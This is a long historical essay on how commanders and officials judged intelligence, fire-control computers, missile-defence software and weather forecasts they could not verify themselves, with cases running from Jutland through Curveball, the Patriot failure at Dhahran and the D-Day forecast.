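Jellicoe wrote that if he had received all of this, he would have had little or no doubt about the German route. He was defending his reputation after years of criticism, so his word alone should not settle the matter. But the request for airships named a destination, which answers the *Spectator* correspondent's objection. Bearings could not have produced that information, which answers Hitchens's puzzle. Jellicoe was also already planning to fight and needed only to change course. According to *Naval Gazing*, he could still have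 caught the Germans if the information had reached him in the small hours. The full decrypts would probably have persuaded him to change course, but it is less clear that the 10.41 signal would have done so, even if honestly labelled.

Hitchens could not find out what became of Jellicoe's request for a special cipher. In the Second World War, the Ultra system gave each main headquarters nearly what Jellicoe had asked for, along with an officer who could explain the messages.

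### Curveball

The Admiralty made a good source look mediocre, but in the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies made one bad source look like several good ones.

An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. He had made the plants up. The BND would not let American officers question him and claimed that he would refuse to speak to them. It passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for intelligence from human sources, which circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 report of the presidential commission headed by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces what happened to those reports.

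Nobody took responsibility for checking whether Curveball was reliable. Defense HUMINT saw itself as only a "conduit" and considered a source validated if analysts found his information credible. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre could judge only whether his story was detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already knew, and it was. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used, the analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive American intelligence.

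Policymakers saw much less than the analysts did. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement, stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. These were Curveball, with about a hundred reports, and three others with one report each. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, and by July analysts were using it again. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant that what he described was technically feasible, but ordinary readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable. The Commission noticed a similar effect in the President's Daily Brief, where a steady run of reports on one subject looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source.

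There had been warnings for more than two years. In May 2000 an American on loan to the CIA managed to meet Curveball to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English, which the Germans had said he did not, and that he seemed to have a hangover. By 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although the service was inclined to believe much of what he said.

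That autumn the CIA officer in charge of relations with the German service had lunch with one of its representatives and asked for access to Curveball. By the CIA officer's account, the German told him that Curveball was crazy and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny these views if pressed. The CIA officer passed this on to colleagues, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that plenty of other evidence supported the claims about biological weapons. The CIA's head of operations and his deputy also told the Commission that they had not realised how much depended on Curveball. The people who doubted him most did not know how heavily the claim relied on his story, and policymakers accepted it unaware of those doubts.

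At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an operations officer insisted that nobody had vetted Curveball properly and that his information should not be relied on. An analyst answered that it was detailed, accurate and corroborated by another source. The analyst's view prevailed, and the summary drafted the next day played down the objections. The Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball grew milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the chain of command.

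CIA officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the agency's leaders were warned. The officer who had been at the lunch said that he warned John McLaughlin, the deputy director, and that he mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Tenet denied it. McLaughlin said that he had not known before the speech that any of the material came from a likely fabricator and would never have permitted its use if he had. The WMD Commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but could not say how detailed they were. It found no evidence that anyone had told Powell.

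German officials later told the Los Angeles Times that they had made clear they could not verify what Curveball said. They may have done so in private, but the service officially continued to support his reporting. In December 2002 it agreed that the Americans could use the reporting in public as long as they protected the source.

Powell would probably have dropped the mobile plants if he had known all this, since he and his staff spent several days removing doubtful material from the speech. The Commission thought that readers of the October estimate, if warned, might still have believed Curveball but would at least have known the risk. It is unclear whether a warning would have affected the decision to go to war, because the administration also had nuclear and chemical claims to rely on, and the agencies were wrong about those too.

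### Knowing the source and still believing it

The CIA's work on Iraq's biological weapons suggests that knowing the provenance of the intelligence would not have been enough to prevent the mistake. The analysts knew about Curveball's hangover, the trouble the Germans were having with him and the other service's doubts, and they still trusted him. They had decided that Iraq was hiding such weapons, so when searches found nothing, they took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. People who are that convinced can explain away a warning about a source as easily as a photograph of a wall that contradicts his account.

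Curveball's defenders changed their minds only after outside evidence emerged, and even then slowly. After the invasion, investigators in Iraq learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had started there. He had also been abroad when he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers. Some analysts and managers at CIA headquarters defended him until travel records confirmed his absence in January 2004. In March the Germans finally let the CIA question him directly. Over three days, according to a declassified record at the National Archives, he did little to clear up the contradictions, and the CIA's questioners concluded that his account of events after 1995 was unreliable. The agency withdrew his reports in May, more than a year after the war began.

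In another part of the case against Iraq, the agencies could have checked where a report came from but did not do so for months. A foreign intelligence service had passed the CIA the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers about the supposed deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon had serious doubts about them, but the CIA's analysts did not ask for copies until months later. In the meantime the CIA kept answering policymakers' questions without mentioning the doubts, and the president referred to Iraq's search for African uranium in his State of the Union address.

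When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the papers, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. They contained forged signatures, wrong job titles and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The WMD Commission called the failure to examine them a major failure of the intelligence system. The agencies had had access to the papers from October onwards, and neither secret methods nor a lack of technical knowledge had prevented an examination.

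## How did gunners and air defenders know when to trust a fire-control computer?

Anyone who read the Niger papers with care could see that they were forgeries, but looking inside a fire-control computer is much less use to most of the people who depend on it. In the Second World War, the captain of an American destroyer fired his main guns where a machine below decks, the Computer Mark 1, pointed them. Under its covers he would have seen, in the words of *Computer Mark 1 and Mods* (1945), "a chaotic maze of gearing and motors". The manual's publisher, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was the US Navy office responsible for guns, assured readers that the maze was really quite orderly. But no captain could have told from the gears whether the next salvo would hit, so he had to judge the machine in other ways.

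### Aiming at a moving ship

A gunner who aims straight at a moving ship will miss it, because the ship keeps moving while the shell is in the air. If the ship is crossing in front of him at 30 knots (about 15.4 metres per second) and the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, he must aim about 309 metres ahead of the ship, which is more than the length of any battleship. At a range of 10,000 metres, that lead is an angle of about 1.8 degrees.

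A gunner has to aim ahead of a moving target, and this distance, called the lead, will be wrong if his figures are wrong. Suppose his shells take 20 seconds to arrive. If a ship is doing 30 knots and he thinks it is doing 27, they will land about 31 metres behind where they should. An aircraft at 240 knots would travel nearly 2.5 kilometres in the same time, and a 10% error in its speed would put the shells almost 250 metres out.

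Suppose a ship 10,000 metres away is coming straight towards the gun, and the shell averages 500 metres per second. The shell would need 20 seconds to cover that distance, but the ship will have come 309 metres closer by then, so the shell has less far to go and arrives after about 19.4 seconds. In 19.4 seconds, however, the ship comes only 299 metres closer. The gunner has to adjust the time and the distance until they agree. He must also allow for gravity, wind, the sideways drift of a spinning shell, and the rolling of his own ship.

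Fire control mattered little before 1800 because ships fought at 50 yards or less, according to *Introduction to Fire Control*, a chapter of the US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*. As ranges grew, officers could work out the correct aim on paper, but the target had moved by the time they finished. Early in the twentieth century they began plotting a target's range against time, which showed how fast the range was changing. Engineers then built a machine with a clock that multiplied this rate by the time elapsed and added the result to the last measured range.

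Naval officers went on using the paper method to analyse a shoot afterwards. Most captains could not follow how the gears worked, but the Navy could still check the calculation, because somebody with the right tables and enough time could work out where the guns should have pointed and compare that with where they had pointed.

### What went into the Mark 1 and what came out

The Mark 1 mainly controlled 5-inch guns, against ships and aircraft. Most of its information came from the gun director, a station high on the ship where a crew kept telescopes and a range finder on the target. The director sent down the target's range, its height above the deck and its bearing. A gyrocompass supplied the ship's course, a log supplied its speed, and a gyroscope called the stable element measured the deck's tilt. The men at the computer entered the wind, the speed at which shells left the gun, and the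 delay between setting a shell's fuse and firing it. An officer in the director estimated the target's speed, course and rate of climb, and phoned the estimates down.

The machine used all this to work out continuous orders for the guns' direction and elevation and for the fuse settings. It sent the guns small corrections for their distance from the director. It also sent signals back to the director to move the telescopes as the target moved.

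More than 150 differentials in the machine added and subtracted, and six disk integrators multiplied a rate by time. In each integrator, a motor turned a flat disk at a steady speed, and a roller picked up the motion from one point on the disk's face. The disk's surface moved faster further from the centre, so the roller turned faster there too. When the roller's distance from the centre was set to match the rate at which the range was changing, its total turning matched the change in range. According to the bureau, most of the gears and shafts that made the machine look complicated only connected these mechanisms.

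The bureau did not want crews to think of the system as automatic. People still had to find the target, keep the sights on it, supply the first estimates and load the guns. The bureau described their work as vital because the system did not do these tasks itself.

### The sights had to stay on the target

The crew could check the computer without understanding its integrators by watching how well its signals to the director kept the telescopes on the target. The computer pointed the telescopes where the target should be, given its estimated speed and course. If the estimates were right, the crosshairs stayed on the target without any help. Otherwise the target drifted away, and the men in the director turned their handwheels to bring it back. As they did so, they pressed a key that let the computer use the size of the correction to improve its estimates of the target's motion.

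The Bureau of Ordnance used an imaginary aircraft to show how a crew could tell that the computer had reached a solution. The officer in the director estimated the aircraft's speed at 240 knots, and tracking began at a range of 35,000 yards. At first the range finder drifted out of focus, because the range was closing at a different rate from the one the computer had generated, and the operator turned his knob to correct it. By 25,000 yards, all three operators were on target without needing to touch a handwheel, and the dial now showed a target speed of 230 knots. Lights at the computer showed the men below that it had reached a solution, and firing could begin as soon as the aircraft came within range.

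The computer took time to correct its estimate of a target's speed. The Bureau of Ordnance's *Gun Fire Control System Mark 37* (1949), a guide to operating the director, computer and guns, gave figures for this. An error in the speed shrank to 36.8% of its size over each interval, called a time constant. If a target was flying at 300 knots and the computer started from 200, its estimate would be 263 knots after one time constant, 286 after two and 295 after three. On older systems a time constant was 14 seconds at a range of 20,000 yards, long enough for the aircraft to fly more than two kilometres. If the aircraft turned, the process had to start again.

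Steady sights showed only that the computer had the target's motion right. A fault in the part that allowed for wind or gravity would not have moved the telescopes. Steady sights also did not prove that the target was real. By 1949 some directors had a radar that could follow a target by itself, and the guide warned that it might lock on to a shell burst, or that two aircraft flying close together might make it track a point midway between them. That point would move as smoothly as an aircraft, so the computer could reach an excellent solution for a point in empty sky. The bureau suggested that the operators look through their telescopes when they could, to confirm independently what the radar was following.

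### Problems with known answers

Crews could also test the computer outside combat by giving it problems whose answers they already knew. The Bureau of Ordnance's *Computer Mark 1 and Mods Maintenance* describes three main kinds of test.

The "A" tests were fifteen problems with fixed inputs and the clock motor switched off. For the first, the operator set his own ship's speed at 38 knots, the target's at 300 knots and the range at 10,000 yards, along with more than a dozen other quantities, and read the results off the dials. In the manual's example, the dial showed a gun bearing of 348 degrees 22 minutes instead of the correct 348 degrees 19 minutes, an error of about nine yards at that range. The crew worked out the average and largest error for each output over all fifteen problems and compared them with printed limits.

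The "B" tests checked the integrators with extreme cases that magnified any fault. In one, a target 22,000 yards away approached at 395 knots while the ship steamed towards it at 35. After a minute and a half the range should have been 212 yards, and the manual's sample record shows 220. "C" tests used constantly changing inputs, which made them closer to real tracking, but they were factory tests that crews did not normally run at sea.

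Each test covered only part of the machine. In the "B" tests, a "minute" was a set number of turns of the time shaft, however long they took, so a computer with a slow clock could have passed all of them. The bureau knew this and had crews check the clock separately with a stopwatch.

Almost anyone could follow the instructions and write down the readings, but the bureau thought it took experience to judge what they meant. It also thought an experienced man could notice trouble from the feel of a handcrank or the sound of the machine while the results were still within limits. He might have found it hard to explain that judgement to a captain, who would then have been relying on an opaque judgement about an opaque machine.

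### Where the machine was wrong by design

A Mark 1 in perfect working order could still give wrong answers. Its designers had accepted approximations because a machine equally accurate for every combination of inputs would have been several times as large. The operating manual warned that the errors in the "A" tests did not accurately reflect those approximations. The fifteen test problems checked the mechanism and were not representative of the problems a crew would meet in action.

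The form for the "A" tests listed two expected fuse settings for the first problem, although the shell, target and range were the same. The answer was 13.09 seconds for computers up to serial number 780 and a different figure for later ones, which the makers had designed to compute fuses more accurately. An older computer could therefore pass without matching the newer figure.

The manual listed the conditions in which the approximations became dangerous. Accuracy fell sharply if the target was more than 70 degrees above the horizon, if the deck tilted more than 20 degrees, or if the crew kept correcting the target's motion once it was within 1,500 yards. The first limit came from a metal cam cut to follow the secant, which is one divided by the cosine. The secant is 2.9 at 70 degrees and 5.8 at 80, and it rises without limit as the angle approaches 90, so the designers thought it impractical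 to cut the cam any further.

The limit of 1,500 yards is more awkward, because at closer ranges the crew's best check could mislead them. The cam that supplied the effect of range stopped at 1,500 yards, so the computer moved the telescopes too slowly when the target came closer. The crew could still hold the crosshairs steady on the target by correcting in the usual way, but this gave the computer a speed or rate of climb that the target did not have, so the lead was wrong. An operator could not have discovered this from the dials and had to have read about it or heard about it from someone who had.

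This is one reason the manual urged operators to learn how the machine worked inside. According to the manual, an operator who understood this would have justified confidence in the machine and would spot signs of trouble that someone following memorised instructions would miss. He would know, for example, whether moving a handcrank to its automatic position might make the guns or the director swing violently and injure somebody. He would also be better at noticing the director crew's mistakes and judging the tips that crews picked up from other ships.

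The Mark 1 manual said that operators *should* read the detailed description and that maintenance men *must*, while a reader with only a general interest could stop after the first part. A captain could therefore use the computer without understanding it, but the Navy wanted people on his ship who did. Those who argue from precedent that commanders need not follow how a result came about are right about the captain, but they would be wrong to add that nobody nearby needed to.

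### Correcting from the splashes

Gunners firing at another ship could see where their shells fell, which was a better check than any test. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, in its chapter *Surface Fire Control Problem*, defines the fire-control problem as collecting data, computing from them and then making an "arbitrary correction of the results". The correction is arbitrary in that nobody has to know what caused the miss. If the shells are falling 300 yards short, the control officer adds 300 yards, whether the cause was a bad wind estimate, a worn gun or a fault in the computer.

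The 1949 guide shows how to correct fire by radar, on which splashes appeared as marks beside the target. In one example, a salvo of six shells fell in a loose group. The officer was to estimate the middle of the group and move it onto the target by adding 300 yards and shifting the aim 30 mils, or about 1.7 degrees, to the right. He was not to correct for individual shells, because one might land 400 yards over and another 400 yards short even when the aim was right on average.

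Spotting worked only if the computer's solution stayed steady from one salvo to the next. If the computer reacted to every small jerk of the director, the guns would move between salvos and nobody could use the splashes to correct the aim. The bureau therefore had crews slow the computer's response when firing at ships, even though it then took longer to follow the target's turns.

The bureau told crews firing at visible aircraft "DO NOT SPOT". It allowed that spotting might be possible against aircraft hidden by darkness, because crews then used a slower setting. This suggests the problem was the speed of the engagement, since by the time anyone had seen a burst and judged the error, the aircraft had moved and the computer was already working on a new solution. Because gunners could learn less from their own shooting as targets got faster, crews firing at aircraft had to rely mostly on steady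 sights and on tests they had run beforehand.

### Computing the answer twice

Larger warships carried more than one computer so that, according to the Navy's textbook, they could fire at several targets at once and keep fighting if they lost a plotting room. Field artillery uses duplication as a check. Its rule is that firing data should be computed twice, independently, and the results compared before the guns fire.

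This check depends most on the two people working independently. Suppose each makes a mistake once in a hundred calculations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same calculation only once in ten thousand, and even then they will seldom get the same wrong number. But if an observer has reported the wrong position for the target, both will use that position and agree on data that send the shells to the wrong place. Comparing the answers of several AI systems is a modern form of this check, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes.

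### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery was protecting the nearby air base but never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to a software problem that grew worse the longer the system ran.

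When the Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the range gate, a small region of the sky where the object should appear next if it was a Scud. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software used a value slightly below 0.1.

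The difference was about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ of a second for each tick of the clock. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the error had reached 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
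| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the target fell outside the gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The 687-metre shift is based on a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere in the report, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres, still enough to put the Scud far outside the gate.

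The clock error does not fully explain the miss, however. The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time of day. If both times are too small by the same tiny proportion, subtracting one from the other almost cancels the errors. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

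Skeel found that programmers had changed the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, partly by adding a more accurate way of converting the clock time. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not put it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole 0.34-second error that had been harmless before the change. Testing the new conversion by itself would not have revealed the problem, because the conversion was correct.

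### "Very long" run times

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after the system had been running for eight hours. The office released a correction on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

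Until then, crews could have protected themselves by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 21 February the project office told users that very long run times could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way, but it did not specify how long "very long" was. Officials told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail to track targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

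The project office could easily have worked out how long a Patriot could run before it would lose a Scud. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, and the office knew that the Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would take 20 hours. But its officials did not use the Israeli data in this way. They thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for eight hours at a time. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate in Europe against aircraft, for a few hours at one location before moving. In the Gulf it stood in fixed positions guarding airfields and ports, so any record it had earned in the role it was designed for was a poor guide to how it would perform there.

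Users of the Mark 1 had received better guidance. A naval officer who read that accuracy collapsed above 70 degrees or inside 1,500 yards could check a dial to see whether he was past the limit. An officer at Dhahran could easily have found out how long his computer had been running, but he had no limit to compare it with. A message telling him to restart every eight hours would have been enough, even if he knew nothing about binary fractions.

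Patriot crews were also less likely to notice the fault. When a Mark 1 had the wrong speed for a target, the target visibly drifted off the crosshairs. The Patriot's range gate filtered out signals from outside the region where the computer expected the Scud, so once the prediction was far enough off, the system discarded the signals that would have shown the error.

The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against attaching portable ones because they believed these might cause the system to shut down unexpectedly. They were being careful with a system that people's lives depended on, but this left them without recordings they might have used to judge it. The Israelis did use recorders, and the Army learned of the problem only through their data.

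The missing number may not have caused the 28 deaths, because a battery with a correct clock might have fired and missed. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them.

### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

Officers who watched for a Soviet nuclear attack could not correct their computers by watching where shells splashed, as naval gunners could. In November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed a large missile attack after simulated attack data got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty electronic component twice produced false warnings. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles and found no attack.

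That check worked because the false missiles had entered the system downstream of the sensors, in the computers and communications equipment that carried warnings to the command posts. Comparing one command post's screen with another's would have been a much weaker check, because both might have been displaying the same false data. The officers could decide that the warning was false without knowing what had gone wrong.

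### Who was surest of the machine

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the development of missile guidance, suggested that the people surest of a technology are those who are committed to using it but stand at some distance from the work of building it. Its makers have some doubts because they know its weaknesses, and outsiders doubt it because they distrust the whole enterprise or favour a rival. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty, plotted against distance from the makers, dips in the middle.

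On this account, a commander's own confidence is a poor guide, since he and his staff are likely to be in the trough. He would do better to ask the makers what worries them. Dhahran fits only in part. The project office knew of a weakness that the batteries had not found, but GAO's report contains little about how confident the crews were. The officials in Huntsville had doubts about the software, which they could see, but were too sure about how soldiers in the desert were using the equipment.

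The Mark 1 had the advantage of documented limits. The Ford Instrument Company prepared its operating manual for the Navy, and the appendix opens with a short chapter on the conditions that made the computer's answers unreliable.

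## Why did commanders accept staff estimates they could not work out themselves?

Unlike the Mark 1's manual, a staff estimate seldom includes a chapter on the conditions that would cause errors. But the commander can send for the person who wrote it and ask. A widely copied American memorandum of 1942 advised staff officers to work so thoroughly that the commander would hardly need to ask.

### Completed staff work

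Colonel Archer Lerch drafted *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (1942), a memorandum for the Provost Marshal General, the officer in charge of the US Army's military police. In it he told staff officers to study a problem, settle every detail themselves and bring their chief a single proposed action, so that he "merely approves or disapproves". They should not ask him what to do, however hard the problem was, or worry him with long explanations. Ideally they would hand him one document ready to sign, without comment, and he could ask for an explanation if he wanted one.

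Military and civilian organisations have used the text ever since to define good staff work, although Lerch presented it only as his own office's doctrine. According to the blog navycaptain-therealnavy, some people credit it instead to a Canadian brigadier, G. E. R. Smith.

Lerch expected that a chief would usually recognise the right result at once. That is plausible for a letter or a change of policy in a field the chief knows, but much less so for a weather forecast or a count of enemy divisions, because a wrong estimate can look as finished as a right one. The paper that reaches the chief omits the options the staff rejected and their arguments about them. He can still judge whether the proposal serves his purpose, whether he could bear the consequences if the estimate were wrong, and how far he trusts the officer who brought it.

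Lerch expected staff officers to earn that trust. Before handing over a paper, an officer was to ask himself whether, as chief, he would sign it and stake his professional reputation on its being right. If not, he was to rework it.

The War Department's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1940) made the commander alone answerable to his superior for everything his unit did or failed to do, and did not let him shift this responsibility to his staff. He remained responsible even for an order that a staff officer issued in his name without his knowledge. The Army therefore expected him to answer for work he had not done and might not be able to do, whether or not the law would also blame him for acting on his staff's mistake.

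General Dwight Eisenhower was in this position when he chose a day for the Normandy landings. He heard one agreed weather forecast from one man, much as Lerch would have wished. But he could also judge the forecast in several ways without understanding it.

### Three centres and one presenter

The planners wanted a quiet day with moderate wind and not too much cloud, followed by three more quiet days. They also needed a late full moon and a suitable tide. Only 5, 6, 19 and 20 June offered the right moon and tide, and the forecasters put the odds against good enough weather on any one of those dates at 13 to one. These figures come from Lawrence Hogben, one of the six forecasters.

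The army, navy and air force each had further requirements, and none would give any up. James Stagg, Eisenhower's chief meteorologist, worked out that if he insisted on all of them, the invasion might not start for another hundred years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *One Weather Forecast Changed the Course of WWII*, he drew up his own list of essentials, including wind no stronger than force 4 on the Beaufort scale, about 13 to 18 miles an hour. Eisenhower could understand a limit like that without knowing what causes wind.

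Stagg was a geophysicist who had done little forecasting. *Meteorological Services Leading to D-Day* (Ogden, 2001) explains that the director of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, chose him anyway because the chief meteorologist would have to draw conflicting advice together, present it to the commanders and stand up to their questions. Tact and character were likely to matter more for this than skill at forecasting. Stagg saw no reason why the chief meteorologist should not make his own forecast, but he had no unit to draw charts for him, so he depended on three forecasting centres.

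The American forecasters at Widewing, in south-west London, used analogues. They looked for an old weather map that closely resembled the current one and expected the weather to develop as it had then. Irving Krick, their leading forecaster, believed this could work up to five days ahead. According to the Met Office, the method did well in continental climates but was much harder to apply to British weather. The meteorologist Andrew Charlton-Perez told Smithsonian that machine-learning forecasts now do essentially the same thing.

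The Met Office's centre at Dunstable relied on charts and atmospheric physics. C. K. M. Douglas, the most experienced of the six forecasters, thought forecasts had no scientific basis beyond 48 hours, and sometimes not even beyond 24. His colleague Sverre Petterssen relied more on upper-air measurements and argued with Krick at great length. The Admiralty's forecasters, Hogben and Geoffrey Wolfe, were willing to predict five days ahead, but Stagg never found out on what basis.

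The six men conferred by telephone and rarely agreed easily. Hogben thought the organisers had kept them apart for fear that loud Americans would shout down mild British civil servants. The historian Fleming (2004) recorded in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* that Petterssen would have preferred to have everyone in one place. But the distance let Stagg see how much their initial forecasts differed, because each team made its own before they all sought a consensus, according to *D-Day Analyses*, published by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre.

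They were only partly independent, since all three worked from the same few hundred observations.

### Marking the forecasts

The British and American forecasters began practising together more than three months before the invasion, according to WeatherGuys' *Did weather forecasting play a role in D-Day?* (2025). Stagg presented five-day forecasts at Eisenhower's headquarters every week in April, every day in May, and twice a day from 29 May. The commanders could compare each forecast with the weather that followed.

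When Stagg finally got a British deputy in May, Squadron Leader Robinson, Stagg first asked him to check systematically how the five-day forecasts had turned out. Robinson found that they became rapidly worse on the third, fourth and fifth days. The forecasters would have done as well or better if they had repeated their second-day prediction for those days.

Robinson's comparison is a good test because it includes a method that takes no knowledge of the atmosphere, which is to repeat the second day's forecast. If that does as well as the experts, their work on the later days has added nothing. Robinson's figures had settled, for practical purposes, the argument between Krick and Douglas over whether anyone could predict the weather five days ahead, so Eisenhower did not need to settle it himself or know why such prediction was hard.

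Hogben called the five-day forecasts "terrible", but by his account Stagg gave Eisenhower 18 two-day forecasts that proved substantially correct. The commanders would therefore have to decide based on a forecast for one and a half to two days ahead.

Eighteen correct forecasts in a row is a small sample, since a forecaster who is wrong one time in ten has about a 15% chance of managing it. Most of that May was also pleasant, so someone who predicted fine weather every day would have built up a good record. In early June a steady area of high pressure over the Azores began to shift, and depressions started crossing the Atlantic. The forecasters had earned their record in easier weather than they now faced, much as the Patriot had earned its reputation in a different role from the one it had in the Gulf.

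In the weeks before the invasion, Eisenhower often stopped at Stagg's office to ask what the weather would do for the rest of the day. By evening he would have known whether Stagg was right. John Ross, who wrote a book about the forecast, thinks these conversations taught Eisenhower that he could trust what Stagg told him.

### The questions in June

Only Stagg and his American deputy, Colonel Donald Yates, briefed Eisenhower, because headquarters wanted to keep the team small, according to Gene Pfeffer. The commanders did not hear the forecasters' telephone arguments, and Stagg did his best to hide them. The commanders therefore had to ask questions to find out how firm the agreed forecast was.

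On the evening of Saturday 3 June, Stagg predicted winds of up to force 6, thick cloud and poor visibility for the planned invasion on Monday. Eisenhower reminded Stagg that he had given them a gleam of hope the night before, and asked whether he could be a little more optimistic the next day. Stagg said, "No, sir," because the outlook had worsened too much to reverse overnight.

Eisenhower's question involved almost no meteorology, but it was useful. He had invited Stagg to please him, and when Stagg declined, Eisenhower learned something about the forecast and rather more about Stagg.

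During the night, new observations showed a stormy front heading for the Channel. At a meeting around four on Sunday morning, two hours before the main body of ships was due to sail, Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day. The forecasters' accounts differ over how far they agreed by then. Hogben and Ogden wrote that the Americans gave way and made the forecast unanimous, while Stagg remembered "a deep cleavage and uncertainty" that morning. Forty years later, Krick still claimed that the invasion could have gone ahead on the Monday.

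That evening the forecasters had to predict Tuesday's weather. The American and Navy forecasters favoured going, and those at Dunstable hesitated, then agreed. The commanders all questioned Stagg, and Eisenhower provisionally decided to go. He gave the final order soon after four on Monday morning.

On Sunday, Eisenhower held back the fleet because his forecasters predicted a storm for Monday. The weather was still fine that evening, but by the time he gave the order to go ahead on Monday, the storm had arrived, roughly when they had said it would. He had therefore seen their forecast for Monday confirmed before he had to rely on their forecast for Tuesday.

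He also knew that the forecast was weakest from 7 June onwards. In his memoirs he wrote that this uncertainty worried him because he might land the first waves and then be unable to reinforce them. Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, his deputy, asked Stagg how confident he was in a forecast he had just given. A non-specialist can always ask that question, and can use the answer if someone has recorded how often the specialist's past estimates were right.

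### How much was luck

The success of the landings has tended to make the forecast look better than it was. Anders Persson's *Right for the Wrong Reason?* re-examined it. According to a summary by the American Meteorological Society, the ridge of fair weather that the forecasters expected between two depressions never appeared, and the departing depression lingered instead. Visibility improved and the cloud lifted, but the wind hardly dropped and blew at force 4 to 5 on the day. Ogden agreed that all three centres had been wrong about where the depression would go.

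Eisenhower would have been worse off if he had waited. On 17 June the three centres unanimously predicted calm weather for the 19th, the next possible date for the landings, but a gale wrecked one of the artificial harbours off the beaches. The centres had been more confident in this forecast than in their earlier one, and it was further from the truth. The arrangements for judging the forecasters made it sensible to rely on them, even though their forecasts could still be wrong.

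Hogben thought any one centre alone might have led the Allies to disaster. The Americans would have sent the fleet out on the 5th. The Met Office might have refused both the 5th and the 6th and left Eisenhower with the 19th. Hogben naturally thought well of the Navy's forecasters, and Ogden, a Met Office man, accused him of still "laying down the poison" half a century later. But Hogben credited the discussions between the teams as much as his own skill.

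The Germans relied on a weather expert too. Two days before the landings, Rommel's chief meteorologist, Major Lettau, said that there would be no invasion for the next fortnight. He reasoned that the Allies had let three fine spells go by in May and that nobody could count on more. Rommel went home on leave. By Persson's account, the German weather maps were more realistic than the Allied ones. But Lettau was also predicting what Eisenhower would do, and his skill with weather maps did not help him with that. Commanders who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can at least notice when the expert makes a claim outside his field.

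### Lindemann's figures for bombing Germany

British ministers had a harder case in the spring of 1942. They had to judge an estimate about the next year and a half, so no one could check it against results before they committed the bombers.

The physicist Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, ran Winston Churchill's Statistical Section. Churchill had only a shaky grasp of science and had failed the army's entrance examination twice because of his mathematics, according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*, so he relied on Lindemann more than most ministers rely on an adviser. In a passage quoted by justquotes, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that Lindemann gave the Cabinet a paper with figures for what British bombing could do to Germany in about eighteen months. Lindemann argued in it that the bombers should aim essentially at working-class houses, because middle-class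 houses stood too far apart and would waste bombs.

To make an estimate of this kind, somebody has to assume how many bombers the factories will build, how many flights each will make before it is lost, how many tons of bombs it will carry per flight, what share of the bombs will fall on houses and how many houses a ton will destroy, and then multiply these figures together. Each assumption can look reasonable by itself, but if four of them are each 50 percent too high, the result is about five times what it should be. Ministers could follow the arithmetic and still not know whether to believe the answer.

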